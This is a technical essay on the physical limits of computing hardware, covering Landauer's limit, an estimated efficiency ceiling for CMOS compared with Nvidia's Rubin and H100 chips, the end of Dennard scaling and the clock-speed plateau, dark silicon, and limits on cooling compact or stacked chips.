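Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result turns 16 bits into 8, so a machine that discards the inputs must erase at least 8 bits. That leaves almost no room for discarding anything else. A conventional 8-bit multiplier has a few hundred logic gates, most of which discard intermediate results, so hundreds of erasures per operation would be more realistic for today's designs. At the high end, a commenter on the forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy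 costs* wondered whether a FLOP might take a million erasures, though that was for a games console, which uses longer numbers.

The table shows how much the ceiling depends on the assumption. It compares each ceiling with a current AI chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, or 5 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

| Erasures per FLOP | Ceiling at kT ln 2 per erasure (FLOP/J) | Headroom | Ceiling at 58 kT per erasure (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
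|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 70 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 800,000 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 70,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 70 | 4 × 10¹² | 0.8 |

The last entry is impossible because the chip already exceeds that ceiling, so an 8-bit operation can't involve a million erasures at 58 kT each. It is harder to choose among the other entries. Each tenfold increase in the number of erasures removes 3.3 doublings of headroom, or about nine years at Koomey's slower rate of one doubling every 2.6 years.

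Published estimates of the distance to the limit vary for the same reason. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips can improve by about six orders of magnitude before they approach the limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) finds a gap of only about three orders of magnitude in a pessimistic case where each of a processor's 4.3 billion transistors discards a bit at every step. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues put silicon circuits about 1,000 times above the limit, whereas Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, say that modern computers use a billion times more energy than the limit. The 1,000-fold figure is for a single logic operation. A billion times the limit is about 3 picojoules, which is closer to the energy used by a complete calculation, including fetching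 the data from memory.

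## How efficient ordinary silicon chips can become

The Landauer limit allows far more operations per joule than ordinary transistors can deliver, because a real chip has to make its switches reliable and charge the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient CMOS could become if engineers optimised it entirely for energy. They split the energy of each operation into two parts:

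energy per operation = energy to switch transistors + energy to charge wires

Dividing one joule by this sum gives the ceiling in FLOP per joule. They calculated it for 4-bit operations (FP4), because operations on shorter numbers use less energy and many AI models work with such short numbers. They aimed for accuracy to about an order of magnitude, so they gave each quantity a range rather than a single value.

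### Switching transistors

The first part is the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. For the energy per switch, Ho and colleagues start from a barrier of kT ln 2 and add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. They give kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is the value of kT, and the correct figure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹. The error doesn't affect their final range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, because they got that range by slightly widening earlier estimates of switching energy.

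This range runs from about 7 kT to 240 kT. The low end is unrealistic for ordinary logic, because the formula for thermal errors implies that a 7 kT switch would fail about once in 1,400 operations. The 58 kT needed for an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ is near the middle. Present hardware uses far more energy than even the high end. The paper's list of current energy requirements starts at 10⁻¹⁶ joules for switching a CMOS gate, a hundred times the top of the range, though a gate contains several transistors.

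The model treats all of this energy as lost because ordinary chips discharge their capacitors abruptly. It leaves out adiabatic logic, which charges and discharges capacitors gradually to recover some of the energy.

To count the switches, Ho and colleagues took a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders (circuits that add three bits) with 28 each, and 4 half adders (which add two) with 12 each:

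16 × 6 + 8 × 28 + 4 × 12 = 368 transistors

They rounded this down to 300, because designing a circuit as a whole usually saves a few transistors. About 10 per cent of the transistors in a typical circuit switch in each cycle, so each operation takes about 30 switches.

Real chips use many more transistors than the arithmetic requires. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 gigahertz and performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which works out to about 148,000 transistors for each operation completed per cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier should need about 16 times the 300 transistors of a 4-bit one, or 4,800. The H100 therefore devotes about ten times as many transistors to 16-bit arithmetic as the arithmetic itself requires,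 mostly for control and flexibility. Ho and colleagues set the upper end of their range at 3,000 switches, which assumes a tenfold overhead and no saving from idle transistors.

### Charging the wires

A wire acts as a capacitor. To raise a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V, the power supply has to provide an energy of CV². Half of it heats the circuit on the way, and the other half stays on the wire until the wire discharges, when it turns into heat as well. If an operation charges N wires of average length L, with capacitance C_L per unit of length, the energy is

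E = C_L × L × N × V²

Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of a processor's active power to its wires. They think the share has grown since, because smaller transistors take less energy to switch, while charging a given length of wire takes about as much energy as before.

The capacitance of on-chip wires is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, and industry roadmaps show hardly any change between 2007 and 2022. A better insulator around the wires could reduce it at most about fourfold, because the usual one, silicon dioxide, gives only about four times the capacitance of empty space. Better insulators also tend to be too brittle for chip manufacture. Making wires thinner raises their resistance by more than it lowers their capacitance, and spacing them further apart makes the chip larger. Ho and colleagues still give a range of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre,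 which allows for a tenfold improvement, but they doubt that anyone could achieve it without fairly radical changes.

Ho and colleagues estimated the wire length per transistor from the H100's power draw. If all 700 watts went into charging wires at about 1 volt, and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each transistor would have about 240 nm of wire. (The paper prints 8 × 10¹¹ transistors at this step, but its answer matches the H100's actual 8 × 10¹⁰.) Attributing all the power to wires overstates the length, while using 1 volt instead of the actual 0.7 or so understates it. The estimate is about five times the 48 nm gate pitch of a leading process, and they assume that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink.

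Their range for the length is 12.5 to 190 nm. The upper end is five times 38 nm, the gate pitch the IRDS expected for 2037. The lower end is five times 2.5 nm, the width of an imaginary transistor whose gate is as narrow as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal. imec's 2026 roadmap still has a gate pitch of 39 nm in 2038, so most of the range would require transistors much smaller than any chipmakers have planned.

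For N, they assume one wire per switch, which again gives 30 to 3,000.

### Why voltage cannot fall much further

Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, but today's chips already run at about 0.7 volts, and heat makes it hard to go much lower.

At room temperature, a tenfold change in current requires changing the barrier height by kT ln 10, or about 0.06 electronvolts, so the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts. Engineers can bring a transistor closer to this figure by giving the gate better control of the channel, but no ordinary transistor can go below it. With a supply of V millivolts, the on-state current can be at most 10^(V/60) times the off-state current. This limit is about 2,200 at 200 millivolts and 46 at 100 millivolts.

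Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, derived by Swanson and Meindl, below which a logic gate no longer works at all. The formula is

V_min = 2V_T ln(1 + S/(V_T ln 10))

where V_T is kT divided by the electron's charge, or 26 millivolts, and S is the 60 millivolts per tenfold change. (The paper leaves out the first logarithm, and without it the formula gives 104 millivolts.) At 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues argue that correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more energy than the low voltage saved.

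The most energy-efficient voltage is higher than this minimum because a circuit slows down as its voltage falls, so its transistors leak for longer during each operation. Zhai and colleagues found that below about 0.2 volts, the extra leakage outweighs the energy saved by lowering the voltage in circuits such as a 16-bit multiplier. Another estimate of the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 delivers enough current.

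Ho and colleagues settled on an operating voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy used by the wires, and going to 0.2 volts would cut it about twelvefold. But a chip at 0.2 volts would run much more slowly, so its owner would have to buy many more chips to do the same work in the same time. The model includes only energy, not the cost of the extra chips.

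### Leakage

If each of a chip's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamps at 0.65 volts, leakage would waste 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget. In the early 2000s, the industry expected leakage power to exceed active power within the decade.

Manufacturers avoided this by changing the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around three sides of a raised strip of silicon. Ho and colleagues cite measurements of about 0.2 picoamps of leakage per transistor. At that rate, the same 80 billion transistors would waste only 0.01 watts, while 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second would take about 0.2 watts at the efficiency ceiling they calculate. They therefore leave leakage out of the model.

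Ignoring leakage is reasonable at ordinary voltages but less safe near 0.1 volts. A transistor with very low leakage has a high barrier, and a gate whose voltage can change by only 0.1 volts cannot lower it by much. The designer would have to accept either more leakage or a very slow switch. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the supply voltage stays high enough.

### The combined estimate

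To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each quantity and computing the resulting efficiency. They treated each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. They also correlated the quantities with random strength and direction, since they did not know, for example, whether short wires would go with high or low voltages. These random correlations widened the spread of results.

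The simulation gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation either side of the mean is about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

A hand calculation using the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the product of its two ends) gives a similar answer.

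| Quantity | Most efficient | Midpoint | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (J) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance (F/m) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length (nm) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

From the midpoints,

switching: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

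wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.24² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

The sum is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This efficiency is twice the published figure. Random sampling lowers the average because the larger part in each draw dominates the sum.

The paper has a more confusing error in its figures for wires. It gives a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J for the limit from wires alone, which comes from multiplying by V, but its formula has V². With V², the range is about 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The paper doesn't state which version the simulation used, but the result suggests it used V². With V, the midpoints give only 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and random sampling can only lower that, so the simulation could not have produced 4.7 × 10¹⁵ from the published ranges. The error therefore probably doesn't affect the headline estimate.

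To compare the ceiling with an H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to 16-bit operations. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Their summary for Epoch AI gives the range as 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

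They interpret this as a 50 per cent chance that efficiency will stop improving within another factor of 207, unless the industry abandons conventional CMOS. This is better read as "at least 50 per cent", because the simulation describes uncertainty about where the ceiling lies, and engineers could run out of affordable improvements long before reaching it.

### How far 2026 chips are from the ceiling

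Nvidia's Rubin is the leading AI chip of 2026. The Vera Rubin datasheet lists 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for FP4, half that for FP8 and 4 × 10¹⁵ for FP16. In the notes to its performance comparisons, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per chip in a four-chip system. At that power, an FP4 operation takes about 51 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The table compares each rate with the ceiling, converted by the square rule where necessary.

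| Format | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 |
| FP8 | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |
| FP16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 |

Comparing FP4 with FP4 needs no conversion and gives a headroom of about 240, while starting from FP16 and applying the square rule gives about 130. The second figure is lower because the chip's actual rates don't follow the rule. Under the rule, Rubin should perform 16 times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, but it performs only 8.75 times as many. Going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles the rate.

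The square rule applies only to the multiplier. The energy for moving numbers around the chip grows roughly in proportion to their length, and the energy for clocks and control barely depends on length, so a shorter format saves less than the rule predicts. Nvidia also decides how much of the chip to devote to each format, and the chip doesn't necessarily draw its full rated power in every format. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the FP16 headroom would be about 530 for Rubin and 830 for the H100. The well-known figure of 207 therefore depends almost as much on the conversion as on the physics.

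Power ratings add further uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an analyst who put Rubin's final rating at 2,300 watts. If the published rates stay the same, the FP4 headroom rises to about 310. Nvidia's *DGX Rubin NVL8* page lists about 24 kilowatts for a complete system with eight Rubins. That is 3,000 watts per chip, including processors and networking, which raises the headroom to about 400.

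Nvidia also advertises an FP4 rate of 50 × 10¹⁵ for Rubin, but this is a "sparse" figure, which counts operations that the chip can skip when the data contain enough zeros. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* compares it with the dense rate of the previous generation's B200, which is 10 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia also compares the two chips this way. When dense rates are used for both, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200, not five times.

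### Where the headroom comes from

As a check on the model, present-day values of 300 switches per operation at 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, and 300 wires of 240 nm at 0.7 volts, give 37 fJ per operation, reasonably close to Rubin's 51 fJ. The table shows how the estimate changes if only some of the quantities improve. It uses midpoints unless stated otherwise, so the second row matches the hand calculation above.

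| Assumptions | Switching (J) | Wires (J) | FP4 per joule | Relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1.4 |
| All midpoints | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 480 |
| Voltage stays at 0.5 V | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 180 |
| Wires stay at 190 nm and present capacitance | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 70 |
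| Both of these limits on wires | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 18 |
| Both, with present transistors at 0.5 V | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 3 |

Improving efficiency by a factor in the hundreds thus requires much smaller transistors, shorter wires and a voltage well below 0.5 volts. Chipmakers project little of this in their roadmaps. If transistors stay roughly their present size and voltages stop at 0.5 volts, the remaining improvement is closer to threefold, not counting any savings from using fewer switches per operation. The last row is a rough estimate because the energy for a present-day gate is uncertain.

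This helps explain why some engineers sound much more pessimistic than the 207-fold estimate suggests. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional CMOS as "fast approaching practical limits". Present transistors could be near a practical limit even if the ceiling for the best conceivable ones is two orders of magnitude away.

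### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the energy needed to move data beyond the short wires within an arithmetic unit. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, says that moving data can take more energy than the arithmetic in many modern workloads. Ho and colleagues' own figures for present energy use are 0.6 picojoules to send a bit across a chip and about 5 picojoules to read one from main memory.

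At those rates, fetching a 4-bit number from memory takes 20 picojoules. An operation at the ceiling would take about 0.0002 picojoules, so the chip would have to perform about 94,000 operations with each number it fetched for arithmetic to use as much energy as memory. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows involves about n operations per input number, so the matrices would need about 94,000 rows. Rubin reaches the same balance at about 390 operations per number. Unless memory also becomes far more efficient, a chip's arithmetic could approach the ceiling while its total energy use hardly fell.

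Some omissions matter much less. Current that briefly flows straight from the supply to ground during a switch could raise the total by at most a factor of 1.5, according to Ho and colleagues. They also assume a temperature of 300 kelvin, but thermal energies would be about a quarter higher in a chip running near 100°C.

The model also excludes several technologies on purpose, since it describes only conventional digital CMOS. It leaves out:

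- analogue circuits, which represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents
- optical links, and devices that store bits in electron spin instead of charge
- adiabatic and reversible logic
- memory that performs calculations where the data are stored
- engineered nanomaterials, such as wires made of carbon nanotubes

A chip that used any of these could exceed the ceiling without contradicting the calculation.

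### A floor of 100 femtojoules

Some published limits are much closer to the efficiency of present chips. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that leading systems are approaching a CMOS floor of around 100 fJ per operation, or 10¹³ operations per joule. It cites Ho and colleagues as one of two sources for this.

The figure is hard to reconcile with that source. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about 0.2 fJ for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit one. Under the square rule, their estimate reaches 54 fJ only at 64 bits, which scientific simulations often need but AI rarely does. Katti and colleagues don't specify a precision. The floor for 4-bit operations cannot be 100 fJ, because Rubin already uses about 51 fJ per operation, or 66 fJ if it draws 2,300 watts.

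An energy floor can also be specific to a particular design rather than a physical limit. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a processor for generating text, calculates the least energy a model needs per token by counting only arithmetic. Each multiply-add operation takes 246 fJ, so a model that needs 3.6 billion of them per token has a floor of 0.89 millijoules. Comparing a processor's total energy use with this floor is a sensible way to see how much goes to everything else, but more efficient arithmetic would lower the floor, as the paper acknowledges.

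Ho and colleagues discuss an older estimate that 2005 technology could reach at most about 10¹⁰ 64-bit operations per joule. Rubin's listed rate of 33 × 10¹² per second works out to 1.8 × 10¹⁰ per joule. We can't tell from this comparison whether the estimate was wrong, because Rubin's transistors are several generations newer and the estimate had no uncertainty range.

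## Getting heat out of the machine

The rate at which a chip can shed heat limits how fast it can run. While Dennard scaling lasted, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without changing the cooling much. That ended when supply voltages stopped falling, and clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards.

### Why smaller transistors once ran no hotter

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every length and every voltage in a transistor by the same factor, κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the electrons move at the same speed. The transistor is narrower, so its current I falls by a factor of κ. Its capacitance C is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so that also falls by κ. The other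 quantities follow:

switching delay = CV/I, which falls by κ

power = VI, which falls by κ²

power per unit of area = (1/κ²) ÷ (1/κ²) = 1

Dennard and colleagues built transistors with κ = 5, and the measured currents, once rescaled, closely matched those of the originals. They concluded that the cooling problem would be "essentially unchanged" however many circuits engineers added to a chip.

They also found an exception: leakage, which rises exponentially as engineers lower the threshold (the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on). Shrinking the transistor doesn't change how steeply leakage rises. This hardly mattered for the transistor they started from, which had a threshold of about 2 volts.

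By 2005, designers had little room to lower the threshold voltage further. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculated in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the best threshold for a simple circuit with a 1-volt supply was about 0.18 volts. In a hot chip, each 0.1 volts cut from the threshold raises leakage about tenfold, so another 30 per cent cut would have increased leakage about 3.5 times. Designers could lower only the supply voltage, but then the transistors would switch more slowly. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the high leakage of fast chips was deliberate, because total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 per cent of active power.

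Supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1.3 volts in the early 2000s. It has since taken more than twenty years to fall by roughly half, to about 0.7 volts. Dennard scaling would have halved it in two generations, or about four years.

The table shows why this matters. It gives the change in each quantity when engineers shrink all lengths by κ.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage stays fixed |
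|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 1/κ |
| Clock speed | κ | κ |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | κ² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | κ² |

With a fixed voltage and a typical κ of 1.4, each generation produces twice as much heat per square centimetre as the last. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) therefore projected a fourfold rise over two generations. They suggested either running liquid through tiny grooves in the back of the chip or giving up some speed.

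### The clock-speed plateau

Chips had been getting hotter well before 2005, because the industry never followed Dennard's rule exactly. According to *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985, when Intel released the 80386, and 2005. Voltage had fallen more slowly than transistor size, and designers had raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved. They did this by pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into short stages so that a signal passes through fewer switches per cycle. Pipelines grew from two stages in the 80386 to more than 30 in the last Pentium 4. Faster transistors alone would have brought processors to only about 500 megahertz.

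In October 2004, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and its chief executive apologised for the decision before an audience of 4,000. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* reported that the cancellation ended a 25-year run in which Intel's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold. Markov attributes the cancellation to the awkward cooling that the chip would have needed. Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* quotes an Intel manager: "It was not that we couldn't get there."

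The table gives the clock speed of Intel's fastest PC processors.

| Period | Clock speed at start | Clock speed at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1993 | 5 MHz | 66 MHz | 20% |
| 1993–2002 | 66 MHz | 3.06 GHz | 53% |
| 2002–2004 | 3.06 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 11% |
| 2004–2024 | 3.8 GHz | 6.2 GHz | 2.5% |

The last figure comes from a desktop processor that Intel (2024) advertised as the world's fastest. Even 2.5 per cent a year overstates the improvement, because a modern processor reaches its top speed on only one or a few cores at a time. AMD's desktop processors have peaked at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, and in December 2026 leakers disagreed about whether the next ones would exceed 6 gigahertz.

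Clock speed is the clearest example of a hardware measure that physics has flattened, but its growth doesn't look much like a logistic curve. Growth was fastest in the decade before it stopped, and the slowdown took only about two years. Someone fitting a curve in 2002 would have had no reason to predict a plateau. The industry didn't predict one in its roadmap either. Markov notes that it once forecast 10-gigahertz processors for a generation that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

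The plateau is also far below the limit set by the switch itself, since a transistor still takes a few hundred times as long to switch as Zhirnov and colleagues' minimum. Heat stopped the growth because of how power depends on speed. Active power is CV²f, and a chip near the top of its range needs a higher voltage to run faster. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, then

power ∝ f³, so f ∝ power^(1/3)

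Doubling the clock speed takes eight times the power, so a cooling system that removes ten times as much heat permits a clock only 2.2 times as fast. TechRadar's *Intel Core i9-14900KS becomes the fastest CPU ever hitting a 9.12GHz overclock* describes a team of overclockers (enthusiasts who run chips beyond their rated speed) who used liquid helium to cool Intel's 6.2-gigahertz processor. They raised its clock speed by less than 50 per cent, on a single core.

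### More cores and specialised circuits

By the same cube rule, two cores working in parallel at 79 per cent of full speed, with the voltage reduced to match, use the same power as one core at full speed and do almost 1.6 times as much work. The gain requires software that can divide the work between the cores and a voltage that can still be lowered.

Small cores also make better use of transistors. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, a core's performance grows only as the square root of its transistor count. *The Future of Microprocessors* applies this to a budget of 150 million transistors. That budget could make six large cores, which together would do six times the work of one, or 30 small cores, which together would do 13 times the work of one large core even though each would be less than half as fast.

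AMD's largest Venice server processor has 256 cores and 203 billion transistors, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*. The 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 had one core and 125 million transistors. The transistor count has grown about 1,600-fold, while the top clock speed, just over 5 gigahertz, is only about a third higher.

Designers added circuits for particular tasks, such as decoding video or multiplying matrices. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy fetching and interpreting instructions, which a specialised circuit can mostly avoid. Borkar and Chien estimate that some specialised circuits are 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose cores. AI chips rely heavily on specialised circuits, but the gain is hard to repeat once they do most of a chip's work.

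None of this restored the earlier growth in the speed of single-threaded programs, which run one instruction stream at a time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that their speed grew more than 50 per cent a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards.

### Dark silicon

If engineers keep adding transistors but can't remove more heat, some of the chip, called dark silicon, has to stay switched off. If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, shrinking a transistor by 30 per cent reduces its switching energy by about 30 per cent, but twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so heat per unit of area rises 1.4-fold. The share of the chip that can run at once therefore falls to about 70 per cent after one generation, a quarter after four and 1 per cent after thirteen.

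Borkar and Chien considered a desktop chip of one square centimetre with a power budget of 65 watts. A chip filled entirely with logic would have held 75 million transistors and drawn almost 90 watts. One filled with cache would have drawn less than 10 watts, because only a small part of a memory is active at any moment. A mixture of 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache would have used the whole budget, and this closely matched Intel's dual-core processor of the time.

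In 2014 Markov cited a prediction that 99 per cent of a chip would soon be dark. The prediction was too pessimistic. Graphics processors can run most of their arithmetic units at once during a large matrix multiplication, though at less than 2 gigahertz instead of 5. Engineers call this slower operation "dim silicon". Chipmakers also gave more of the chip to cache, lowered the voltage a little and let chips run at higher power. Phone chips do have large dark areas, but these are useful because a chip may contain 10 to 20 specialised units that run at different times.

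### What limits cooling

Heat leaves a chip through the silicon, a thin layer of paste or solder, and a metal plate, and then enters air or a liquid. The flow through each square centimetre is

q = (T_chip − T_coolant)/r

where r is the thermal resistance of that path. Suppose the chip may reach 95°C and r is 0.5 degrees per watt for one square centimetre. Coolant at 45°C then removes 100 watts per square centimetre, and coolant at 20°C removes 150. Colder coolant usually needs refrigeration, which uses electricity. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, note that Nvidia's newest racks can run on 45°C coolant without chillers.

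The coolant must also carry the heat away:

heat removed = volume of coolant per second × heat capacity × temperature rise

A cubic centimetre of water absorbs about 4.2 joules for each degree it warms, roughly 3,500 times as much as the same volume of air. This is why makers of AI systems have moved to direct liquid cooling, which pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the chips.

An H100 package draws up to 700 watts. The Blackwell packages sold in 2025 draw 1,000 to 1,400, and Rubin draws 1,800 or perhaps 2,300. Rubin's two main chips have a combined area of about 16 square centimetres, so they would release 110 to 140 watts per square centimetre if all the heat came from them. The true average is somewhat lower because the memory beside them also produces heat, but the busiest spots release much more per square centimetre than the average.

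A rack with 72 Blackwell packages draws around 120 kilowatts. Nvidia's figure of 24 kilowatts for a system with eight Rubins implies about 216 kilowatts for 72, including the other processors and the networking. Removing that much heat with air that warms by 15 degrees would take 12 cubic metres of air per second, a wind of about 9 metres per second through the whole front of the rack. Water warming by the same amount would need a flow of 3.4 litres per second.

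Engineers can lower the thermal resistance further by cutting channels into the silicon, so that liquid flows within a fraction of a millimetre of the transistors. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease of Stanford tested this in 1981. Their water-filled channels removed 790 watts per square centimetre with the silicon 71 degrees hotter than the incoming water, a resistance of about 0.09. With the 50-degree margin in the example above, such channels would remove about 550 watts per square centimetre, five or six times as much as a path with a resistance of 0.5.

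Microsoft reported a similar test on a modern graphics processor in September 2025. Channels about as wide as a human hair, etched into the back of the chip, removed heat up to three times as well as a cold plate and reduced the silicon's maximum temperature rise by 65 per cent. The channels must be deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the chip, and the package must never leak. These requirements help explain why the method took so long to get from the laboratory to a working server. Even a fivefold improvement in cooling would let the clock run only about 1.7 times as fast, though it would help much more with packing chips closely together.

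### A compact machine has too little surface

A sphere keeps its parts closer together than any other shape of the same volume, which shortens signal delays, but it also has the least surface through which to lose heat. For a sphere of radius R that cools only at its surface,

removable heat = 4πR²q

volume = (4/3)πR³

time for light to cross = 2R/c

If the sphere has a radius of 10 cm and each square centimetre of its surface can shed 100 watts, it can lose about 126 kilowatts. That is roughly the power used by the 72 Rubin packages in a rack, but the sphere is slightly smaller than a football. Light crosses it in 0.67 nanoseconds and takes about 7 nanoseconds to travel the height of a rack.

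However, the surface can't remove heat fast enough for a ball full of working chips. The heat it can remove per unit of volume is 3q/R, or 30 watts per cubic centimetre. A chip that releases 100 watts per square centimetre and is 0.8 mm thick produces 1,250 watts per cubic centimetre. Only 2.4 per cent of a solid ball of such chips could run at once. For all of them to run, the ball's radius could be no more than 2.4 mm.

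A larger spherical computer can lose more heat, but signals take longer to cross it. At a given energy per operation, a hundred times the throughput needs a hundred times the surface area, which means ten times the radius and ten times the delay. If each operation used less energy, the same surface would support more computing. For now, shrinking a rack into a ball would speed it up very little, because most of the delay between chips comes from electronics and software.

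Channels inside the sphere relax the limit on heat. Suppose parallel channels take up a fifth of the volume, and so a fifth of the cross-section, and water flows through them at speed v, warming by ΔT on average. Then

removable heat = 0.2 × πR² × v × 4.2 J/(cm³·°C) × ΔT

Coolant flowing through the channels at 1 metre per second and warming by 20 degrees carries away about 530 kilowatts, four times what the surface alone can remove. Making room for the channels without losing any circuits increases the radius by only 8 per cent, so signals take 8 per cent longer. Channels filling half the volume could carry away 1.3 megawatts, and the radius would grow by 26 per cent.

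The formula still contains R², because the water also has to enter through the surface. For a larger sphere to do as much computing per unit volume, the water would have to flow faster in proportion to the radius. In narrow channels with smooth flow, the pumping power would then grow as R⁵. At 10 cm, half-millimetre channels need only about 100 watts of pumping, but pumping would become an obstacle in a machine several metres across. The sphere also has to take in electricity. Delivering 530 kilowatts at 0.7 volts would require a current of about 750,000 amperes, so the power would need to enter at a higher voltage and be converted inside, which takes up more space.

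### Stacked chips

Chipmakers face a small version of the same problem when they stack chips. Rearranging a flat chip's circuits into four stacked layers halves the width of the device, so signals travel half as far across it, but the same heat has to leave through a quarter of the area. A chip that released 100 watts per square centimetre would release 400 as a stack, which is more than today's cold plates can remove.

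The lower layers also get hotter, because their heat has to pass through the layers above. In a stack of n layers cooled from the top, with a thermal resistance r between neighbours and each layer producing q watts per square centimetre, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

ΔT = q × r × n(n − 1)/2

If q is 100 and r is 0.05, the difference is 5 degrees for two layers, 30 for four and 140 for eight. Stacking many layers of fast logic is therefore impractical with cooling only from above, even if the top surface could be kept cold.

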